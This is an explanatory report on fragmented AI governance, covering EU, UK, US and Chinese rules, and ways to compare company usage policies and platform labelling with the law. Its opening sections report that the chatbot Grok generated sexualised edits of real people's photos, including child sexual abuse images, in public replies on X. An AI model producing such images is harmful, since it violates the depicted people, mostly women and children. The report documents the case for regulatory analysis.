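# Fragmented AI governance and Europe's difficulty in regulating US technology companies

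## Who makes the rules for AI

No single body makes the rules for artificial intelligence. International organisations agree on principles, governments and the European Union pass laws, companies that build AI systems publish policies for their users, and online platforms where people share AI output set their own rules. This is usually called fragmented governance, meaning that several bodies make rules on the same matter and no common authority reconciles them. Fragmentation causes the most difficulty in Europe, because most of the large AI companies and platforms that European regulators supervise are American, and the US federal government wants far less AI legislation than the EU has already passed.

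### One image, five rule-makers

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok, a chatbot with its own account on X, edit the image to undress them in a public reply. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the AI company that makes Grok. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

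In mid-January 2026, it was a crime in Britain to share an AI-generated naked picture of an adult woman without her consent, but not to make one. The offence of creating such an image, or asking for one, began only on 6 February. X's published rules banned posting intimate pictures without consent, yet X had built into its own site a chatbot, Grok, that produced them, using an image function that, Quartz reports, X called "spicy mode". On 14 January X announced that xAI had restricted Grok's image editing, which To Vima describes as a block on users in certain jurisdictions. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would stop undressing real people where that is illegal. The AI company's rule therefore depended on the law where each user was.

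The two public authorities asked different questions about the picture. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of such images spreading and to take them down quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Because of the wording of Britain's Online Safety Act, it could not investigate the making of the same picture in the separate Grok app. On 26 January, the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case about X's procedures. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok into its service, and whether it sent the Commission a report on those risks beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). EU law did not yet specifically ban AI tools that make such pictures. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, while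 the case against X was still open.

### The four layers

No international rule on AI played any part in the Grok affair, which is typical of such rules. States write them, usually at summits, and most are not binding. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, whose 28 signatories concentrated on safety, with the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens with productivity and competitiveness. G20 members have also endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US-backed text that encourages governments to regulate sector by sector and not to set up new regulators. France, Germany and Italy belong to the G20 but still apply the EU's AI law, without penalty. By contrast, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is a treaty that obliges states that ratify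 it to protect human rights and democracy when they or others use AI. But the duty falls on the state, so companies are not bound by the convention until a parliament has turned it into law.

Law is the layer of AI rules backed by courts and compulsory penalties. Parliaments and governments write it, and breaking it can lead to a fine, an order to withdraw the product or, for individuals, prosecution. It commonly binds anyone who sells into the territory, wherever the company has its offices. The law firm Cooley notes, for example, that the EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

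AI companies also write some of the rules on their own. A company's usage policy states what people may and may not do with its model or service, and it binds users because they accept it when they open an account. When a user breaks the policy, the model refuses the request or the company closes the account. Many companies also publish promises about their own conduct, such as the tests they will run before a release. If a company breaks one of these promises, outsiders have little to rely on except contract and consumer law, and the company can usually rewrite the promise before breaking it.

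Platforms, the services where people post, share or sell things, set terms for everyone who uses them. These terms affect AI companies too, since an app store can refuse to carry an AI app. A platform can enforce its terms quickly by deleting a post, showing it to fewer people or closing the account. Normally the AI company and the platform are separate businesses, so the platform may still block a picture that gets past the AI company's checks. Grok and X had the same owner, so this second check was missing.

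### Four European laws

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and requires companies to disclose that chatbots and deepfakes are AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Providers, the companies that develop these models and market them under their own names, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also address "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as a chemical or biological incident or the loss of human control.

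The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also supervises AI systems whose maker built the underlying model and systems inside the largest platforms, while national authorities supervise other systems and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. The highest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

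The Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, governs online services. Platforms must act on reports of illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their service every year, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission supervises these very large platforms, and national authorities mostly handle the others. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a case that took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued the findings, on scam advertisements, some with AI-generated impersonations of public figures, on 3 December 2026. Meta may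 now read the file and reply before the Commission can adopt a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, is a competition law for the few companies that control access to large digital markets, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta. It limits how they can favour their own products and requires them to open certain functions to rivals. This access can determine whether a competing AI assistant works properly on a phone. The Commission enforces the law and can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

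The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is much of the text on which companies train their models. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases, one authority takes the lead, usually the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For many US companies, that country is Ireland.

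### What applies now and what the EU postponed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act before much of it had begun to apply. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, attributes costs that were "heavier than expected" to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems and also adds a ban.

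| AI Act duty | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Applies; AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosing chatbots, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
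| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
| The same marks, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk systems by use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
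| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The Omnibus did not suspend the bans or the duties for general-purpose models, and the law firm Steptoe warned companies in July against reading it as a general pause. It did postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that lawfully sells one unit of such a system before the new deadline may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting those requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption may help a maker of hospital equipment for years, but it helps less if a company rebuilds its software every few months.

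The new ban is narrower than its popular name, the nudification ban, suggests. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The EU regulation's recitals exclude realistic images of partial nudity that show no intimate parts. Many of the "minimal attire" images of the previous winter probably fit that exclusion, and European regulators would still have to use the DSA, the GDPR or national criminal law against the ones that show adults. A provider whose system was not meant to produce banned images breaks the ban only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards are inadequate.

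### The United States and China

Congress has passed no general AI law, but it has acted on particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a White House proposal to replace state AI rules with federal standards without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the text in July. Internationally, however, the administration defends each country's right to set its own course. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact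 Summit* (2026) refers to "the rejection of global governance" in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

The administration has asked companies for promises instead of binding them by statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models, under a framework that the government did not publish. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asks the president to release the framework. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to monitor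 what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent committee of the board receive all the reports.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies added some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold the first board review, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

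Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is fast, giving companies three months from signature to bring in outside auditors, while the EU's high-risk rules will take more than three years from adoption to application. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord mentions possible future laws. Each company hires its own auditor, as very large platforms do under the DSA. A company that misses the accord's December deadline has only broken a promise to the president, whereas a platform must send its DSA audit to the regulator and publish it, and the Commission can fine it if it fails to reduce its risks.

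China regulates AI by law and began doing so before the EU. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required providers to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The content rules serve the state's political controls as well as safety. Since September 2025 China has also required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content, and platforms must check user uploads for the marks. Beijing endorsed the Carolina Principles along with the rest of the G20, a sign of how little they require.

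### When fragmentation does harm

Much of this variety is harmless. In February 2026 Britain made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes, and in December the EU banned the tools for making them. A company can obey both rules. Fragmentation is harmful when rules impose conflicting duties, leave gaps, or make people do the same work twice.

Rules for AI rarely conflict so directly that obeying one means breaking another. Usually one rule is just stricter, and the company either follows it everywhere or varies its product by country, as X did. The AI Omnibus comes close to creating a direct conflict. Safeguards against child sexual abuse material count as adequate only if they demonstrably work, and the obvious test is to try to make the system produce the material. Possessing such images is a crime, and in Britain this includes wholly artificial ones. The Omnibus allows for this testing where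 national criminal law recognises a defence for legitimate work. An engineer in a member state with a narrow defence could face prosecution for running tests meant to show compliance with the AI Act.

The clearest gap is in British law. Ofcom explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search the web and it cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, its rules generally do not apply to a picture made privately for one user unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. The same model could therefore make the same picture in two places, and Ofcom's investigation would cover only one of them. In the EU, a company seems to have created the gap itself. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the DSA assessed Grok. She argues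 that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had a duty to assess it and did not.

That failure comes more from enforcement than from fragmentation, and it leads her to ask whether Europe needed a new ban at all. There is a good case for the ban, because the DSA's risk duties apply to very large platforms, while most nudification tools are small websites that would never be designated as such. The AI Act covers these tools on paper, but nine of the ten most popular were still available in the EU as the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

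Companies complain most often about duplicated work, and the EU has partly accepted the complaint. An EU regulation moves AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the machinery rules, because the two might overlap, and lets the Commission lift AI Act requirements where other product laws already protect people equally well. But the regulation also creates some duplication. Officials need a platform's consent to use information obtained under the DSA for the AI Act, or vice versa, and must request it again if the company refuses. Several inquiries into one event may also examine different issues rather than duplicate work. In Britain, Ofcom is looking at how the Grok images spread, while the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority, is looking at how xAI used personal data to develop and run the model.

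Having several rule-makers may also work better than having one. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied policing and groundwater, called such arrangements polycentric and argued that overlapping authorities can learn from each other's experiments and make up for each other's failures. The Grok case partly supports her view. Ofcom opened its investigation two weeks before the Commission did, and X announced restrictions two days after Ofcom acted, although these cannot be credited to Ofcom alone because X also faced public anger and pressure from the British government. The DSA, written with social networks in mind, gave the Commission grounds for a case against X ten months before the AI Act had any ban to apply. Regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation in their favour, is also harder when they must win over several rule-makers separately. With a single rule-maker,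 a delay can affect everyone at once, as happened with the high-risk rules.

The argument is weaker where a company can follow each country's rules only in that country. X blocked users from undressing real people in images only where the law forbade it. The block does not protect a woman in Dublin or London whose photograph is online if the person typing the prompt lives where it is legal. Large companies can also afford to run a different product in each market, which a small European competitor often cannot.

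## Comparing a company's written rules with the law

Officials who want to hold an AI company to European law usually begin by comparing its public usage policy and terms of service with the statute. The comparison shows which harms the company has told its users to avoid and which legal duties it never mentions, and gives officials a short list of clauses to test or ask about. It seldom proves a breach by itself, because most of the law concerns what companies do rather than what they publish.

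### The procedure

Start with one risk, such as emotion recognition or intimate deepfakes. Comparing everything with everything yields hundreds of rows that nobody will use.

The next step is to collect the texts and record the date of each. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, amended the AI Act, so a copy from before that date lists eight prohibited practices instead of ten. Company texts change more often and disappear more easily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps old versions online, and its *Usage Policy* (2024) carries a notice that a newer version has replaced it. But of the six AI companion services in Zhan, Xu and colleagues' *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), only Grok published its earlier terms. Officials should therefore save a dated copy on the day they open an inquiry.

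The next step is to split each text into single rules and record who must act, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and with what exceptions. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, for example, bans marketing or using systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to work out sensitive traits such as race, religion, political views or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, and categorisation in law enforcement. Recording the rule only as a ban on biometric categorisation would omit both exemptions.

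Software makes this mistake too. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined tools that tell companies how the AI Act classifies their systems. One tool asked about "real-time biometric identification" and classed every system with that feature as prohibited, although the ban covers only law enforcement use in public places. A company with a private system could continue only by wrongly answering that none of the listed practices applied. Another tool avoided the problem by including the conditions in the question.

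Each rule then gets a label from one list of categories, whichever document it comes from, so that a statute's "emotion recognition" and a company's "inferring how people feel" end up in the same row. A second person codes the same texts without seeing the first person's labels, and the two settle their differences afterwards. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

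κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. In Yuan, Wang and colleagues' *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese chatbot users, two authors sorted 200 social media posts by relevance. They agreed on 93.5% of the posts and reported a kappa of 0.86, which implies about 54% agreement by chance.

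The disagreements are more useful to a regulator than the score, because if two trained readers code a clause differently, the company's lawyers will probably find the second reading too. AI models can also disagree. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each turned Article 5 into a set of formal conditions, and their versions of the biometric categorisation ban differed on an edge case.

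### Three kinds of gap

When a company's policy omits something the law requires, the omission can itself be a breach of the DSA or the GDPR, because both laws prescribe part of what a company must publish. The DSA requires platforms to set out their content restrictions in clear language, and the GDPR requires privacy notices to state how long the company keeps data or how it decides that period. The AI Act's bans apply to conduct, so leaving one out of a usage policy is weak evidence of a breach, especially as such policies commonly tell users to obey the law in general.

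More often, a company's policy forbids something the law allows. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI-written answers, although no European law prohibits them. Companies are mostly free to be stricter than the law, but the DSA requires platforms to consider users' freedom of expression when they apply their restrictions.

Readers most easily miss a gap between two texts when both use the same word in different senses. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, found that TikTok's definition of AI-generated content includes anything that machine learning has generated or modified. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, uses the term only for work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. A drawing with an AI-retouched background would therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv. The obvious remedy is shared definitions,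 which someone would have to negotiate.

### Where the method comes from

The best-known early attempt to classify laws and company policies under one set of categories is Zeng and colleagues' *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). It covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line without AI tools and recorded each risk that a document named explicitly. OpenAI's restrictions on tailored legal, medical and financial advice overlapped with Google's ban on unlicensed professional practice, so the researchers merged the overlapping parts into shared categories. Google's mentions of accounting and government services became separate categories because they had no counterpart elsewhere.

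This produced 314 specific risks, which the researchers grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four: system and operational, content safety, societal, and legal and rights risks. Policies from DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories. Wider coverage is not necessarily better. DeepSeek's policies covered the most, partly because Chinese law makes companies forbid things like "undermining national unity", which Zeng and colleagues call censorship. Government documents tended to describe broad social harms and leave out narrower ones that companies addressed, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

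The counts exclude Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, whose policies were too general to code, so they make the industry look somewhat better than it is. They measure whether a document mentions a risk, and a passing mention counts as half. Some of the documents are also out of date, since President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI in January 2025 and Anthropic has replaced its policy.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) later turned the 314 categories into a safety benchmark, so that researchers could compare what models do with what the documents restrict. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) built a tool to automate the reading. It uses a language model to check a developer's description of its system against five texts, including the AI Act and the GDPR, in under two minutes for about $3. Its scores had a rank correlation with experts' scores of 0.76 for how relevant a provision was and 0.63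 for how seriously a system violated it, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. That is accurate enough to tell an official which provisions to read first, but not accurate enough to support a finding against a company.

### A worked example: Anthropic and the ten prohibited practices

Article 5 of the AI Act is a good provision to compare first because it is short and, like a usage policy, consists of prohibitions. The legal column below paraphrases Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July amendments marked. The company column paraphrases the revised policy that Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced on 15 August 2025 and that took effect a month later. In a real case, officials would use the version in force on the date of the conduct.

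| Article 5(1) | The AI Act bans | Anthropic's policy bans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Products that use such techniques to distort behaviour by impairing decisions | Policy wider: no harm test |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same effects | Deceptive or abusive practices that exploit the same characteristics | Policy mostly wider: no harm test |
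| (ba) | Systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Sexually explicit content | Policy wider for users, silent on the provider's safeguards |
| (bb) | Systems that make child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated | Match for users, silent on the provider's safeguards |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | Each wider in one respect |
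| (d) | Predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality alone | Predictive policing | Policy wider, but its term is undefined |
| (e) | Untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases | Collecting biometric data without permission | Overlap, with different tests |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring emotions anywhere, with the same exceptions | Policy wider |
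| (g) | Biometric categorisation to infer listed sensitive traits, with exemptions | The same, without the exemptions | Policy wider |
| (h) | Real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Tracking people without consent, including by facial recognition | Policy mostly wider |

The policy is stricter than the Act in most rows. In row (g), its list of sensitive traits matches the Act's, in the same order, which strongly suggests that the drafters worked from the Act. The update lists "regulatory developments" among the reasons for the revision, along with user feedback, product changes and enforcement priorities.

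Row (c) most deserves an official's attention. A bank that told its customers it was rating their social behaviour, and got their consent, would seem to satisfy Anthropic's clause. The AI Act prohibits such scoring if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, even when customers have consented. The bank would still be breaking Anthropic's general instruction to obey the law, but anyone who read only the specific clause would misunderstand what is allowed.

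Anthropic's policy and the AI Act can also use the same term in different senses. The policy does not define consent. For intimate images, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Act now requires consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", so a ticked box in a long set of terms would probably not be enough. The policy and the Act also differ on "inferring emotions". The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the legal ban to inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so it does not cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. Anthropic's clause is broad enough to cover that software, which matters because Claude mostly reads text.

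The two documents also apply to different parties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. The AI Act's bans cover Anthropic itself and those who use its systems professionally. If a system could foreseeably make banned intimate images, its provider also needs what Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* calls "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Telling users not to make the images is unlikely to be enough. An official who compared only the prohibitions would see a match and miss the provider's own duty.

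Some of the policy's restrictions have no counterpart in the AI Act because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Keeping these restrictions can still harm the company. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a tracker of company policies, reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

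### Forty social media platforms

The largest recent comparison of platform rules, by Gao and colleagues, covers 40 platforms. They took 20 from an earlier study of content moderation and 20 from the top 1,000 sites on the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity. Two researchers visited each site to check that it offered an English service and met their definition of social media. The platforms include Facebook, TikTok and X, but also Yelp, Goodreads, Stack Overflow and several pornography sites.

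Between April and June 2025, the researchers ran a scraper that saved 2,518 pages mentioning AI, including terms of service and company blogs. The software extracted each keyword with the five sentences on either side. Two researchers separately removed irrelevant material, such as pages about using AI to moderate content, and kept 431 passages from 29 platforms. One researcher refined the categories using material from nine platforms, and two then coded the whole set and discussed their disagreements. They did not calculate an agreement score, so readers cannot tell how often the coders differed.

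Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules on users' AI-generated content. The other 13, including Bluesky and Tumblr, had only general rules, which still apply to AI content. Fandom and Substack had no explicit rules for such content even though they offered their own AI features. The researchers sorted the explicit rules into six approaches.

| Approach | Platforms, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Applying existing content rules to AI content | 25 |
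| Disclosing or labelling AI content | 18 |
| Giving users information and controls | 17 |
| Controlling the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limiting how users earn money from AI content | 6 |
| Restricting the posting of AI content further | 5 |

Most platforms had therefore written few new rules. They had added a phrase such as "including through artificial intelligence" to an existing rule against impersonation or fraud. This may be adequate for harms that AI only makes easier to commit, but it helps less with questions the old rules did not cover, such as who owns an AI-made song. Only a few platforms, mostly those for creative work or sharing knowledge, had addressed such questions.

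Nine platforms defined AI-generated content or a related term, fewer than had rules about it. Only Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok gathered their main rules on one page. Thirteen platforms said that they label AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to contest a wrong label. Testing is needed to find out whether platforms apply the labels at all.

Medium, an essay site, pays some writers through a partner programme. The company states on its help page that writers who put AI-generated work behind the paywall lose this income and that "there are no appeals". The DSA requires platforms above a small size to let users complain about decisions that cut off their earnings. Medium may offer European users a complaint route that the help page does not mention, so a European regulator's next step would be to ask Medium.

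Google funded the study, employs one of its authors and owns YouTube, one of the 40 platforms examined. The recommendations do not obviously favour the company, since they call for regulation and more duties on platforms. The scraper missed PDFs and pages that blocked it, so a platform recorded as having no rule may have had one the researchers never saw.

### Companion services in China and the West

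Zhan and colleagues compared the privacy policies and terms of six services that offer a romantic AI partner, three Western (Nomi, Replika and Grok's companion Ani) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao). They drew up their categories with the GDPR and California's privacy law in mind for the Western services, and China's personal information law for the Chinese ones. They used the laws to decide what to look for and did not assess compliance. Two of the researchers coded every document independently.

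All six said they might use customers' content to train or improve their systems. Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao let users refuse, but Zhumengdao's users had to write to the company to do so. Replika's terms gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over what users wrote, and Nomi's allowed the company to use such content in a financing or sale of the business. There were also contradictions between privacy policies and terms. Grok's privacy policy, for example, listed limited purposes for sharing data, while its terms included a licence to share user content for "any purpose".

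A European authority may object to some of these texts as they stand. Most of the services said they would keep data for as long as necessary or as the law required. European data protection authorities have said in their transparency guidance that such a general statement does not satisfy the GDPR. The missing opt-outs are weaker evidence, because whether Replika or Nomi must offer one depends on its legal ground for training, which an official would have to ask about.

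National law most clearly influenced the Chinese documents. All three Chinese services promised to label AI output and told users not to remove the labels, as Chinese rules require. No Western service mentioned anything similar, but the Western texts dated from before August 2026, when the EU's labelling duties began. The Chinese services also described using real-name checks to identify minors, and a verified minor on Maoxiang could not leave the app's restricted mode before turning 18. Replika and Nomi said they were for adults but described no checks. Grok accepted users aged 13 and over but warned that its output might include "sexual situations". Six services are too few to represent either market, and the paper calls itself preliminary.

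### When a company goes further than the rule

Companies often present a product change as required by law, and China's rules on human-like AI services show why officials should check that claim. Five agencies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Yuan and colleagues summarise the provisions and describe what each company did. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors but not for adults. Providers must also let users copy their chat histories, give notice before closing a service, and remind users when they have been chatting for more than two hours.

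Around that date, three large companies stopped letting users, adults as well as minors, create their own AI characters. Tencent removed the feature from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed it from Doubao and Qianwen in July. Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao stayed open with tighter limits for minors. Xingye, for example, closed its minor mode between 22:00 and 06:00. ByteDance also owns Maoxiang, and its notice to Doubao users said they could create new characters there. Since ByteDance removed the feature from one app and kept it in another under the same rule, the rule's text alone cannot have required the withdrawal.

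The study draws on 89 posts from the social network RedNote, with about 3,400 comments and replies, in which users disagreed about why the feature was withdrawn. Some blamed the regulators, while others suspected ByteDance of steering them towards a product that earned more. One commenter objected that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was made for role-play, so the two services were not comparable. The rules also require a provider that finds a major safety risk to restrict or stop the service, and a cautious company might have withdrawn the feature for that reason. Yuan and colleagues warn against inferring a cause from the timing.

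A company's measure can also fall short of the rule it is meant to implement. One user reported that Doubao offered no way to export conversations, although the rules require a way to copy them and Doubao's notice had suggested exporting the text. The researchers did not test this. In Europe, an official faced with a similar withdrawal would ask the company to name the article that required it.

### Why policies diverge from the law

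A company that serves many countries saves money by writing one set of rules for all of them. Meta's rules, for example, "apply to everyone, all around the world". A company that does this tends to adopt the strictest rule from each place, or replace precise legal conditions with a broad ban that no country's law contains. This probably explains much of the Anthropic table. A ban on inferring emotions anywhere is easier to write and apply than one that depends on whether the person is at work.

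A usage policy is a contract, and its main legal use to the company is to make the customer responsible for misuse. Pinterest tells businesses that they are "solely responsible" for judging whether the output of Pinterest's own AI tool is fit to publish. Maoxiang makes users bear the consequences of relying on what its characters tell them. As a result, such policies cover in detail what users must not do but include little about what the company must do, even though the AI Act places many of its duties on the company. A contract may let the company recover money from a customer, but it does not transfer a provider's legal duty to someone else.

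Platforms that depend on advertising have a further reason to set rules stricter than the law, because much of what advertisers dislike is legal. In 2017 large advertisers pulled their spending from YouTube after their advertisements ran beside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money. Pressure from advertisers can also make a policy strict about embarrassing content while leaving it vague about harms that advertisers don't see, such as keeping private messages for too long.

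Companies also revise their rules faster than legislatures revise laws. Anthropic gave a month's notice of its 2025 changes, and Grok's terms let the company notify most users of a change by updating the date at the top. This can help the public, because a company can ban a new kind of abuse long before a parliament does. But revisions can also remove detail. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 policy described security and operational risks at length, while the 2024 version mentioned system security only briefly. A shorter policy gives outsiders less detail to hold the company to, though it does not show that the company had become more lenient.

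### What the texts cannot show

A company's public documents contain only some of its rules. Moderators work from internal guidelines, and large customers negotiate their own contracts. Anthropic has said that it may agree different restrictions with some government customers, so the published policy alone does not establish what a particular ministry may do with Claude. Translation adds another uncertainty. The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they operate, so an official in Warsaw has to check the Polish version as well as the English one that most researchers read.

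A written rule is also weak evidence of what the product will do. When Gao and colleagues collected their pages in the spring of 2025, X was one of the 14 platforms with published rules for the output of their own AI tools. About half a year later, X's tool, Grok, was posting public replies with images that digitally undressed people.

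## Testing whether platforms label AI-generated images and video

An official can test whether a platform labels AI content by uploading some and checking for a label. Journalists and researchers have done this several times since 2025. Platforms labelled about a third of the uploads in an October 2025 test and about three-fifths in a smaller test in September 2026. A missing label does not always mean that someone has broken the law, because the AI Act puts its labelling duties on the company that makes the AI tool and on those who publish professionally, not on the platform that shows the content.

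### What Article 50 requires

The first duty in Article 50 that concerns images and video requires providers to put a machine-readable mark, meaning one that software can find without human help, in what their systems generate. Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as separate requirements, so a company that marks its images but offers no detector does not comply. A picture needs a mark if the system replaces a face in it, but not if the system only crops it or corrects its colours.

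The second duty falls on the "deployer", the Act's word for a person or firm that uses an AI system professionally. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without any special tool or action, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. Under the guidelines, a deepfake can show a person or event that does not exist, as long as it plausibly could and the picture could mislead someone. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a disclosure, but the deployer may place it where it does not spoil the work.

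People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the second duty, and the guidelines give the example of someone who posts deepfakes on social media. An influencer who regularly earns money from such posts is not exempt. Neither duty applies to platforms that only carry other people's content, although the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve the marks. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

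Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December to meet theirs (Ropes & Gray, *You talkin' to me*). An unmarked file from an older system therefore did not prove a breach in September, but it would be much stronger evidence of one now.

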